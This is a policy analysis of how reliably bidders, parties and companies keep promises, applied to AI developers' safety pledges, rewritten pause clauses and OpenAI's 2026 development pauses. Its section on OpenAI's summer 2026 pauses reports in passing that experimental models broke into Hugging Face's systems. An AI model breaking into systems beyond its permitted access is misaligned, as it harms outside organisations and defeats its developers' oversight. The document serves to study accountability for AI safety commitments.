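In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, held an auction called the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund. Internet providers bid for subsidies to connect rural areas, and the provider that asked for the least money won. The winners promised to serve about 5.2 million homes and businesses for $9.2 billion over ten years. *Broadband Deployment* (2026), a report by Congress's auditing office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that defaults have affected 38% of both the money and the locations.

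Providers defaulted on about 89% of the defaulted locations before they had received any money for them, while the FCC was still checking whether winners could do the work. Telecompetitor's *RDOF Defaults Keep Coming* blames the timing of the FCC's vetting, which was not thorough until after bidders had won. By then the FCC had turned away the other applicants, so nobody was in line to replace a winner that failed.

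An estimate in Broadband Breakfast's *What Happens to the Estimated $2.8 Billion in RDOF Defaults?* attributes nearly $2.5 billion of that sum to three bidders, LTD Broadband, SpaceX and Starry. "Default" is slightly misleading for some of these cases. Fierce Network (2025) lists about 630,000 defaulted locations for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, but the FCC itself rejected Starlink's bids in 2022. Excluding those locations from both the defaulted and total counts lowers the default rate from 38% to about 29%.

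Winners that passed the checks have done much better so far. They were responsible for about 3.4 million locations and have defaulted on about 215,000, or 6%. That share could still rise. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Carriers of September 1* (2026) sets the deadline for full service at the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on when the FCC approved the provider. Providers then get another year to catch up, so the FCC won't start recovering money for missed final targets until 2029, nine years after the auction.

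Auctions of this kind can have low default rates. GAO reports that an earlier FCC auction, part of the Connect America Fund, also gave subsidies to the lowest bidders but lost less than 2% of its locations to default. That auction was much smaller, so the comparison can't prove that better vetting would have prevented the later auction's high default rate. Congress nevertheless acted on the idea in a May 2026 law that requires the FCC to examine applicants' finances, technical ability and business plans.

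Default counts can also miss undeclared failures. Koduru (2025) used a tool to look up which plans providers offered at homes that Connect America Fund subsidies were supposed to cover. Only 33% of the homes could get service that met the FCC's standards, and 55% could get any service. The fund also paid subsidies outside the auction, so these figures don't contradict GAO's. But they show that a provider can stay in a program and not be counted as a default, even if it doesn't serve everyone it was paid to serve.

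### Jobs promised for subsidies

States give companies tax credits, loans and grants in return for promises to create jobs. The competition for these awards is looser, because the states often compete for the company as well. The Ohio Auditor of State's *Independent Accountant’s Report on Applying Agreed-Upon Procedures* covers awards that closed out in the year to June 2025. Nineteen of 55 companies with job creation tax credits (35%) had met their job commitments, as had two of five companies with state loans.

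Ohio's results looked far better eight years earlier, in 2017, when its attorney general reported that 213 of 272 awards, or 78%, were in substantial compliance, according to JD Supra. The definition of compliance may explain part of the difference. The Ohio Attorney General's *2018 Report to the General Assembly* (2018) defines substantial compliance as reaching at least 90% of targets, so a company that promised 100 jobs and created 90 would pass. The 2017 total also includes other kinds of award besides the tax credits.

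Officials can raise the delivery rate by loosening requirements after an award is made. In 2020 Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, found that only half of the loan recipients whose awards closed out in 2018 had substantially complied. He also said the state's development agency had weakened or removed requirements in road grants, which made some recipients compliant after the fact (Associated Press, 2020). Awarding bodies have a reason to do this, since a failed award embarrasses the people who made it.

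A simple count of met and missed targets also hides how much results differ. Findley Machine & Tool, an Ohio firm, created more than four times the jobs it had promised, according to the Herald-Star (2025), but a simple count treats it the same as a firm that just reached its target. The state's development department told the paper that the audit was a snapshot and that it does take money back from companies that fail. But in a sample of 92 tax credits, the auditors judged that the department had done too little or nothing in about 40% of the cases where jobs fell short, Signal Ohio reported.

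### From past rates to a forecast

Planners usually estimate a project's risk by thinking about that project in detail. The company that built the Channel Tunnel did this in 1987, when it told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost about twice its forecast. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl argue that nobody can predict which geological or safety problem will affect a given project, but that past projects show how much such problems tend to cost.

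Reference-class forecasting turns this into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a group of similar past cases, called the reference class, and lists how they all turned out. The forecaster then places the new case somewhere in that list and adjusts the forecast if there is good evidence that the new case is different.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg apply it to the Olympics. Their reference class is 23 Games, with cost overruns ranging from 2% to Montreal's 720%. Half of the Games overran by more than 118%, and about a fifth by more than 273%. A city that estimates hosting will cost $5 billion should therefore budget $10.9 billion if it will accept a 50% chance of running over, and nearly $19 billion if it will accept only a 20% chance. Hosts typically add 10% to 15% to their estimates.

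Optimism tends to return when forecasters adjust for a particular bid, because every bidder can name something special about its plan. Paris planned to save money by reusing existing venues and building very little, but nobody had shown how much reuse would save. By the time of the study, Paris was 115% over its bid, almost exactly the median overrun. Forecasting the median would therefore have been more accurate than forecasting a smaller overrun because of the reuse plan.

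### Choosing a class for a safety pledge

The same procedure works for safety pledges if the awarding body can find a suitable class. Different pledges fail in different ways, so no single class suits all of them.

| Reference class | Share that kept the promise | Common reasons for failure | Similar AI pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport projects | 14% met the cost estimate | Difficult ground, changed plans, low estimates | Build a secure data center for $2 billion |
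| Concessions won by bidding, outside telecommunications | 54% not renegotiated | The firm wants to invest less or charge more | Spend 10% of compute on safety research |
| Rural Digital Opportunity Fund | 62% of locations not in default so far | The winner could not show it could do the work, or costs rose | Supply a testing tool that the bidder has not yet built |
| Ohio job tax credits | 35% of companies met their job commitments | Weak demand, or a change of plan | Hire 50 safety researchers |

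The construction figures, though the best known, are a poor match for a pledge to set aside compute. A tunnel can overrun because the rock is softer than expected, even if the builder does everything right. A developer that already holds the chips can put 10% of them to work on safety whenever it likes. If it doesn't, it probably preferred to use them for something else.

This could make the delivery rate for compute pledges higher or lower than the rate for tunnels. A developer won't run into soft rock, but it might profit from moving chips from safety work to a product, whereas a tunnel builder can't profit from letting the budget overrun. Because these effects work in opposite directions, adjusting the 14% figure to fit compute pledges would be little better than guessing.

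Concessions are a better comparison, because the winner often has the means to keep its promise and a financial reason not to. In the samples from Guasch, Global Infrastructure Hub and Benitez, the share of contracts that were not renegotiated ranges from 32% to 70%. An awarding body could therefore start by assuming about a 50% chance that a winner will deliver a compute pledge in full on its original terms, and treat any estimate from a third to two-thirds as reasonable. This is a judgment based on an analogy, and good data on AI developers should replace it. Because the concession figures come from signed contracts, the starting estimate should probably be lower for a pledge that appears only in a press release.

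Suppose a developer's contract requires it to use 10% of its new compute on safety for three years, as it promised, and the awarding body can give the chips to a rival. This award is more like an electricity contract than a water contract, because governments had other electricity suppliers, and 10% of electricity contracts were renegotiated. The body might therefore raise its estimate that the developer will keep its promise from 50% to 65%. It shouldn't raise it to 90%, because electricity differs from water in many ways besides the number of suppliers. If the body also has a strong inspector, it shouldn't add another large increase for that, since Guasch's figures don't show how much each advantage contributes.

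Proof that the developer met a similar condition on an earlier award would be a reason to raise the estimate of how likely it is to deliver. Its promise to work hard on safety doesn't justify a higher estimate, because every bidder will make the same promise.

Reference classes are least reliable when many cases can fail for the same reason. Soft rock under one tunnel doesn't affect a tunnel in another country, but a worldwide chip shortage would tempt every developer to cut its safety share at the same time. If five winners each have a 50% chance of delivering, an awarding body might expect two or three to keep their pledges, but in a shortage it could easily find that none do.

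## What trackers of political and corporate pledges find

A concession can contain dozens of promises, but a count of renegotiated contracts doesn't distinguish between them. Some researchers and campaigners instead track each promise separately and record what happened once its deadline passes. They have done this on a large scale for political parties, companies with climate targets, and food companies that promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Parties are the most like bidders for compute, because they make promises to win something scarce and then hold it for years.

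### Election promises

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) tracks more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Their 2016 manuscript of the same study covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns, but gives the method and counts in detail.

The researchers identified the pledges in each party's election program. They counted a statement as a pledge if it committed the party to a specific action or outcome and evidence could later show whether that had happened. The verb mattered much less, so "we support" followed by a particular tax cut counted, because anyone can look up the tax rate. They excluded statements like "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" because no evidence could settle whether the party had done so. The resulting delivery rates therefore cover only testable promises. A party that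 makes nothing but vague promises has no delivery rate, and readers could easily mistake that for a clean record.

The researchers checked each pledge against laws, ministerial decrees, budgets and other sources, and graded it as fully, partly or not fulfilled. A government that promised to cut a tax from 20% to 15% and stopped at 17.5% would have partly fulfilled its pledge.

Researchers agreed less about which statements were pledges than about how to grade them. When nine researchers read the same Canadian manifesto, pairs agreed on average 74% of the time about which statements were pledges. When seven researchers graded 40 pledges, pairs agreed 93% of the time. The grading test was fairly easy, though, because a specialist on each country had already collected the evidence and given everyone the same file. Two people working separately might not find the same evidence.

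Across 12 countries, parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled 59% of their pledges (5,044 of 8,547). British governments had the highest rate, at 86%, and governments in Ireland, Bulgaria, Austria and Italy had the lowest. Yet in 31 of the 33 countries covered by a survey that Thomson and colleagues cite, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises.

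Some of the pledges behind the 59% figure were easy to keep. Parties kept 89% of the 755 pledges to leave things as they were, and without those the rate falls to 56%. In Germany, 45% of the losing parties' pledges were also at least partly fulfilled, either because the winners had promised something similar or because almost any government would have done the same. Some of what the winners promised would presumably have happened anyway too. An AI developer that promises to continue its existing safety tests is likely to keep its word, but the awarding body may gain little from the promise.

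Parties that governed alone were much more likely to fulfill their pledges. Sweden's Social Democrats, governing alone, at least partly fulfilled 87% of theirs, while the four-party coalition that followed fulfilled 68% at least partly. Thomson and colleagues also compared governments across all 12 countries, adjusting for economic growth, time in office and other factors. The odds of fulfillment were 66% lower under a majority coalition than under a single party with a majority. A pledge with an 80% chance of fulfillment under such a party would have about a 58% chance under such a coalition.

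Coalition parties fulfill fewer of their pledges than single-party governments, probably because they need their partners' consent. Pledges shared by two coalition partners had nearly twice the odds of fulfillment. The prime minister's party fulfilled its pledges more often than its junior partners did, but running the ministry responsible for a pledge gave a party no detectable advantage. Single-party governments without a parliamentary majority did about as well as those with one.

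This is good evidence for a real difference, though countries that usually have coalitions also differ in other ways. The gap remains in comparisons between governments of the same country, but it is no longer statistically significant when the model also accounts for who held the prime minister's office and several other details, perhaps because too few countries in the sample had both kinds of government.

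### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

Companies can stop mentioning a promise more easily than a party with a printed manifesto can. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines 1,041 firms that had set targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 and reported them to CDP, an organization that collects companies' environmental data. Of these firms, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (8%) failed, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on a target they had not yet met.

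When 2020 arrived, for example, Finnair's financial statements did not mention the target the Finnish airline had set for that year, and it had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Pledges that companies stop mentioning pose the same counting problem as pledges that nobody can judge. Suppose companies make 100 pledges, of which they are known to have kept 50 and broken 10, and they stop mentioning the other 40. A tracker that ignores those 40 divides 50 by 60 and gets a delivery rate of 83%. A tracker that treats them as failures divides 50 by 100 and gets 50%. If the companies actually kept all 40, the true rate would be 90%.

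Companies can also raise their score under the first method by not reporting. If they stop reporting on five of their ten broken pledges, their score rises from 83% to 91%, although they have kept no more pledges. Under the second method, it stays at 50%.

The share of climate targets met is 88% if the vanished targets are ignored and 61% if they are counted as failures. Jiang and colleagues could partly check which figure is closer, because many of the firms had continued to publish their emissions. Among firms that had dropped a target for their total emissions, 63% would have missed it. If the same share applies to all 320 firms whose targets vanished, about 118 would have met them, and the overall rate would be about 72%.

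An awarding body that wants to predict emissions should use about 72%. If it wants to know how often companies stand by their promises, 61% is better, because a company that drops a target has released itself from the promise even if it later reaches the number. Both figures may be somewhat high. The firms graded themselves, and a firm that met one target and dropped another counts as having met its targets. Jiang and colleagues also excluded firms that had stopped reporting to CDP.

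Firms could benefit from announcing targets and face little penalty for missing them. Jiang and colleagues found media coverage of only three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. On average, failing firms saw no significant change in their share prices, media coverage, environmental ratings or number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when firms announced the targets.

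The three companies whose failures made the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all acknowledged missing their targets in their own reports. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by almost 6% and FedEx's by about 4%, after adjusting for market movements. Two companies are too few to show that the articles caused the falls. If they did, investors punished firms that had admitted failure and overlooked the other firms that had missed their targets. Of the 78 such firms whose reports Jiang and colleagues could find, only 26 had acknowledged the failure. An awarding body that searches the news for a bidder's broken promises will probably miss most of them.

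### Cage-free eggs

The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal advocacy groups, runs the best-known tracker of cage-free pledges. It persuades food companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens, then publishes a yearly count of the pledges kept. The alliance has reasons to want both a high rate, which suggests that its campaigns work, and a low one, which puts pressure on companies that are behind.

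The Open Wing Alliance's *Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Report* (2022) counts only pledges whose deadlines have passed and sorts them into "Fulfilled," "Reporting" (partly fulfilled, with public figures) and "Not Reporting." Companies that do not report stay in the total, which lowers the fulfillment rate. The report does not explain what happens to pledges that companies withdraw. If those are removed from the list, the rate rises for the same reason as in the example of 100 pledges.

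A pledge counts as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs are cage-free, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review by a research group that serves animal advocates. Trackers may also ask a supplier or rely on an outside audit. Faunalytics also covers the Better Chicken Commitment, a promise about chickens raised for meat, for which silence is much more common:

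| Pledges | Rate if silent or vanished cases are left out | Rate if they count as not kept |
|---|---|---|
| Climate targets due in 2020 | 88% | 61% |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2022 | 96% | 89% |
| Better Chicken Commitment, due by 2025 | About 25% | 6% |

The cage-free row uses figures from the Open Wing Alliance (2023), which found that 89% of companies had fulfilled their pledges, 4% were reporting progress and 7% were silent. For the chicken commitment, 76% of companies had published nothing on progress, so the two methods give results that differ by a factor of four.

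By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free pledges due in 2024 or earlier. Abby Jade Sarfas of The Humane League, a founding member of the coalition, wrote in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (2025) that this record boded well. But more than 1,000 pledges were due in 2025, about as many as in all earlier years together. Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled 93% of the older pledges but only 64% of all pledges due by 2025. If equal numbers were due in 2025 and in all earlier years, companies had fulfilled only about 35% of the 2025 pledges.

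That 35% will probably rise as companies finish late or publish their annual reports, but the older pledges were still a poor guide to the newer ones. Companies that chose early deadlines may have been the most eager or had the easiest suppliers to change, while Faunalytics notes that many companies adopted a common benchmark date without a realistic plan. A developer's record can similarly mislead if its easiest safety promises come due first.

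The yearly rate also does not account for lateness. A pledge due in 2020 but met in 2024 counts as fulfilled in the 2025 report. Betts (2025) announced the 92% in a forum post, where one commenter suggested counting the pledges companies had met by the end of the deadline year. Another pointed out that the rate gives every company equal weight, so it would overstate progress for hens if the biggest egg buyers were the ones falling behind.

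Some of the biggest buyers have now changed their promises. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaign press release, lists ten international companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed doing so in Asia. Unilever reports using 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%, and it has said it will end the global commitment. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Sodexo has extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries. A tracker that replaced each old promise with the new one could record all three companies as on course.

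Other companies have said less. HP Hood, an American dairy company, removed its cage-free policy and stopped publishing information about its egg sourcing, according to Sustainable Food Business. Chick-fil-A was more open, stating on its website that it might miss its 2026 cage-free deadline because of bird flu and other industry problems, as Fox News reported in *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge*. But it did not disclose how many of its eggs are cage-free, so outsiders can't tell how close it came.

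### What separates promises kept from promises broken

Researchers have tested some differences between groups with statistical controls and reported others as simple comparisons, but the rest are guesses. None of the tests was an experiment, so even the best-supported differences might have other causes.

| Difference | Finding | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governing alone or in coalition | Parties governing alone fulfill more | Tested with controls |
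| Experience | Parties that have never governed fulfill fewer pledges than parties already in office | Tested with controls; the effect is weaker within coalitions |
| Ambition of a climate target | Ambitious targets are no more likely to end in reported failure | Tested |
| Media attention to a firm's emissions | Firms with more coverage meet more targets and drop fewer | Simple comparison |
| Polluting industries | Firms meet fewer targets, mainly because more targets vanish | Simple comparison |
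| Public reporting on eggs | Companies that report also make more progress | Correlation; each may cause the other |
| One requirement or several | Companies fulfill far more cage-free pledges than chicken commitments | The gap is real, but the explanation is conjecture |

The finding on ambition is weaker than it looks, because companies can drop ambitious targets before missing them. In the energy industry, only two firms reported failure but about 39% let their targets disappear, so counting only reported failures would make energy companies look unusually reliable.

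Compulsory reporting may not solve this. Jiang and colleagues found that firms met fewer of their targets in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, because more targets disappeared there. Dropping a target may be the easiest way out for a firm under scrutiny, or firms elsewhere may exaggerate their success because nobody checks. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for whether disclosure rules work. A rule requiring companies to report on every past target until its deadline would at least keep them from dropping targets unnoticed.

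The number of requirements could explain much of the gap between the egg and chicken pledges. A company can keep an egg pledge by changing one thing about how hens live, but to keep the chicken pledge it has to meet all five requirements, which include more space, slower-growing breeds and outside checks. The new breeds are expensive, and many British companies have made progress on space and living conditions while resisting the change of breed. The chicken campaign is also younger, which could explain some of the gap, and Faunalytics can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

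Some companies may also have kept their egg promises because the law left them little choice. Ten American states have banned cages for laying hens or restricted sales of eggs from caged hens, and the European Union banned the barest kind of cage from 2012. This matters to an awarding body because it needs to know what a developer will do when only the promise binds it.

A safety pledge that the developer's own managers can carry out may be more reliable than one that also needs approval from a cloud provider or a large investor. This is conjecture based on an analogy with coalition governments, and nobody has tested it on AI developers.

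The overall fulfillment rates are 59% for election pledges, 61% for climate targets and 64% for egg pledges. All three exceed the 50% starting estimate for a compute pledge in a contract, but the comparison is too generous to show that promises without legal force do better. The election figure includes partly fulfilled pledges, and the companies set their own climate targets, which averaged a cut of about 24%. Companies also weren't competing for an award that went to whoever promised most, so they had less reason to inflate their promises.

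## How AI companies have treated their public safety pledges

AI companies have made most of their safety pledges to the public, often at a government's request, and with no compute or contract depending on the pledge. Nobody has tracked these pledges one by one, as political scientists do with the pledges in party manifestos. The closest attempt covers promises that companies made to the White House in 2023.

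Seven companies signed that list in July 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Four of the eight commitments were about testing and security. Companies would have people attack their models to look for dangers, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four were about public trust, and covered labeling AI-made images and audio, reporting what models can and can't do, studying risks to society, and working on problems like cancer and climate change. The White House set no penalty for breaking a commitment and no procedure for detecting a breach.

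### Silence and breach in the White House scores

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. The promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity for weights, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. For each company and indicator, two researchers separately looked for a document from the company, public by the end of 2024, showing that it met the indicator. The company got one point if they found enough evidence and zero otherwise.

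The two scorers agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments. The graders of election pledges agreed more often, but they had an easier task.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The average is 53.3% in the results section of the published conference paper, 54% in the paper's abstract and 52% in the web abstract by Wang and colleagues. The 53.3% figure is the best one to use because it matches the averages given for each round of signers.

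Companies scored lowest on model weight security, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Google and Amazon each met one. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%, so the 22.9% that the paper also gives for this average can't be right.

A zero for weight security means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company protected its model weights. The company may still have protected them, since one with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting included a promise to tell the public anything. A company therefore gets a zero both for publishing nothing about its models' limitations, which probably breaks its pledge, and for publishing nothing about its security, which may not. An awarding body could assess security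 better by asking bidders to show it their arrangements in confidence.

Some scores are too generous. The labeling commitment has the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no images or audio received full marks. The average was 84% among the eight companies that do make them. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against the commitment. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

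The scores also do not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but this is good advertising and they would presumably have done it anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing non-public information with the government, by giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. That access was a concession, and it is better evidence of good faith than reporting capabilities.

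The 53% average is the share of indicators for which companies published evidence, so it doesn't support the 50% starting estimate for a compute pledge.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are easier to judge because they had a deadline. Sixteen companies signed them at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, including nine that had signed the White House list. Each promised to publish a safety framework (its rules for testing models and for responding if they prove dangerous) by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

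In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signers of the pledge, so about 63% of those signers had published one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before signing, so they were promising to keep doing what they already did. Of the other thirteen signers, seven (54%) published a framework.

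xAI's framework was only a draft when the deadline came. The company promised a finished version within three months and took about six. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed in Seoul as Zhipu, still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The institute also told the French company Mistral, another signer, to publish a full one.

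A company can meet a deadline by publishing a useless framework, so quality also matters. The index is the best-known attempt to judge it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard rather than against the other companies. They could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

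| Company | Overall grade (out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Signed in Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes, as Google |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes |

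xAI shows how a company can publish a framework and still get little credit for it. Its document sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the panel found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. At Google DeepMind, the panel couldn't tell which internal body can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

Most of the indicators behind these grades measure whether a company does what the panel thinks it should, regardless of what it promised, so the grades don't show how often companies keep their pledges. For example, Z.ai got a D- for its framework even though it doesn't have one, which the institute says largely reflects Chinese regulation.

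The panel also leans toward caution about AI. The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and none of the seven experts works for an AI developer. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, started a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI and calls the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in the web edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Another, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A company that kept every promise could still lose marks on two of the 37 indicators, which cover whether it answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute also organized.

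The leaning probably affects how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank. Wang and colleagues, using a mechanical rubric and different evidence, also ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta. But both exercises give higher scores to companies that publish a lot, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Disputes over reports and safeguards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. It published a short report about three weeks later, which critics said left out important details. In August, some sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had earlier described the March release as experimental, replied that it was keeping them.

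Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared after millions of people could already use the model, too late for outsiders to object before the release. In Seoul, companies promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, but they set no date for reporting on a particular model. The White House commitment on public reporting is more specific, since it covers every significant new public release, but it has no deadline either. Without a deadline, the delay wasn't a clear breach, and "kept late" seems a fair description.

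OpenAI faced a similar accusation in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the company had broken its own safety commitments in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. The coding model was the first that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is ambiguous about which models need safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It requires these safeguards before OpenAI widely uses a model with High cybersecurity ability inside the company. The requirement has no exceptions, but the description of the risk beside it refers to models that combine hacking skill with the ability to work alone for long periods. A critic can take the requirement to cover every model with High cybersecurity ability, while a company in a hurry can conclude from the description that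 a model unable to work alone for long periods is exempt.

The forum essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the framework's High threshold for cybersecurity was vague and that nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough.

### Promises to stop, and how companies rewrote them

The most demanding pledge an AI company can make is to stop building a model it can't make safe. Several companies made this pledge and have since weakened it.

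Anthropic said in 2023 that its new Responsible Scaling Policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the new policy's reasoning that if one developer paused while others pushed ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe."

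The argument has some force, because if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and they wouldn't slow down, pausing would give less careful companies the lead. But that was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and presumably benefited from making it. A promise to stop is only useful if the company keeps it even when stopping would hurt the company, and competition is the main reason it would.

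OpenAI's 2023 framework barred it from releasing any model that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards. The April 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. OpenAI can now release a model with High capability once it judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This may weaken the pledge less than it seems to, because the old ratings also took safeguards into account, but OpenAI now decides what is sufficient instead of applying a fixed limit.

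The same revision added a clause that lets OpenAI "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the clause could apply even to a model at the highest risk level. It also reported that reactions were mixed, with some experts praising OpenAI for publishing the update and for its clearer risk categories.

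Those conditions could have been looser, and requiring the company to announce the change would at least keep it from happening unnoticed. The last condition is weak, though, because a company can easily be more protective than a rival that has no protections.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework provided for pausing deployment or development if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before protections were ready. Its February 2025 revision adds that adopting the framework's measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." Google DeepMind reasoned that such measures protect society only if every major developer takes them. Meta's 2025 framework called for stopping development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a rival had released an equally capable model, Meta's model could stop meeting that condition without becoming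 any safer.

The Future of Life Institute concluded that all four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks in general. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." His claim overstates what the documents allow, since at least OpenAI's still makes release depend on safeguards, although OpenAI decides whether they're good enough.

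All four companies had also signed the Seoul pledge, which committed them "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. They never withdrew from it. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can raise them and still technically keep the pledge.

Competitor clauses, like a chip shortage, could make many pledges fail at once. If five winning bidders each promise strong safeguards unless a rival drops its own, one reckless company could release all five from their promises in the same week, even if it never bid.

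AI companies are again talking about pausing development, this time together. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such offer depends on several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies has offered to pause first or defined what would trigger a pause.

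### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

The best evidence that a company will give something up for safety comes from OpenAI, which stopped several kinds of work after its experimental models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its other posts from that summer give this sequence:

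| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Just after the July attack | Stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let work resume case by case |
| In the following weeks | Paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release |
| August 7 | Announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model, and paused the Astra work that didn't meet new security rules |
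| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause, and said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that run |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

Commentators disagreed about whether OpenAI's slowdown was the fulfillment of a promise or a new decision. Under the 2025 framework, once a model reaches Critical ability in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune and Axios both said the framework had committed OpenAI to the slowdown. That is right for some of the stoppages, but probably not all.

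OpenAI seems to have done more than it had promised when it paused training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra played no part, and OpenAI had never rated any earlier model Critical. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards aren't working, the framework obliges it only to check the evidence and review the safeguards.

OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI expects to reach it, so OpenAI had to act on Astra by August 7. It's less clear that it did enough. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says it paused only the activities that fell short of its new security requirements and continued other work on Astra. On a strict reading of the framework, OpenAI should have halted all work on Astra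 until it had finished writing a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the new requirements were that standard, or that on August 7 it hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. The framework doesn't settle the point. It also allows OpenAI to end a halt by specifying safeguards, which is much quicker than building them, although a separate rule still requires adequate safeguards during development.

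The largest training run was for future versions of Astra, which OpenAI had little reason to expect would be less capable than Astra. The Preparedness Framework therefore required better safeguards for the run, and holding it until those existed was one way to comply. But OpenAI also wanted more evidence that the models would behave as intended, and said its approach "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework."

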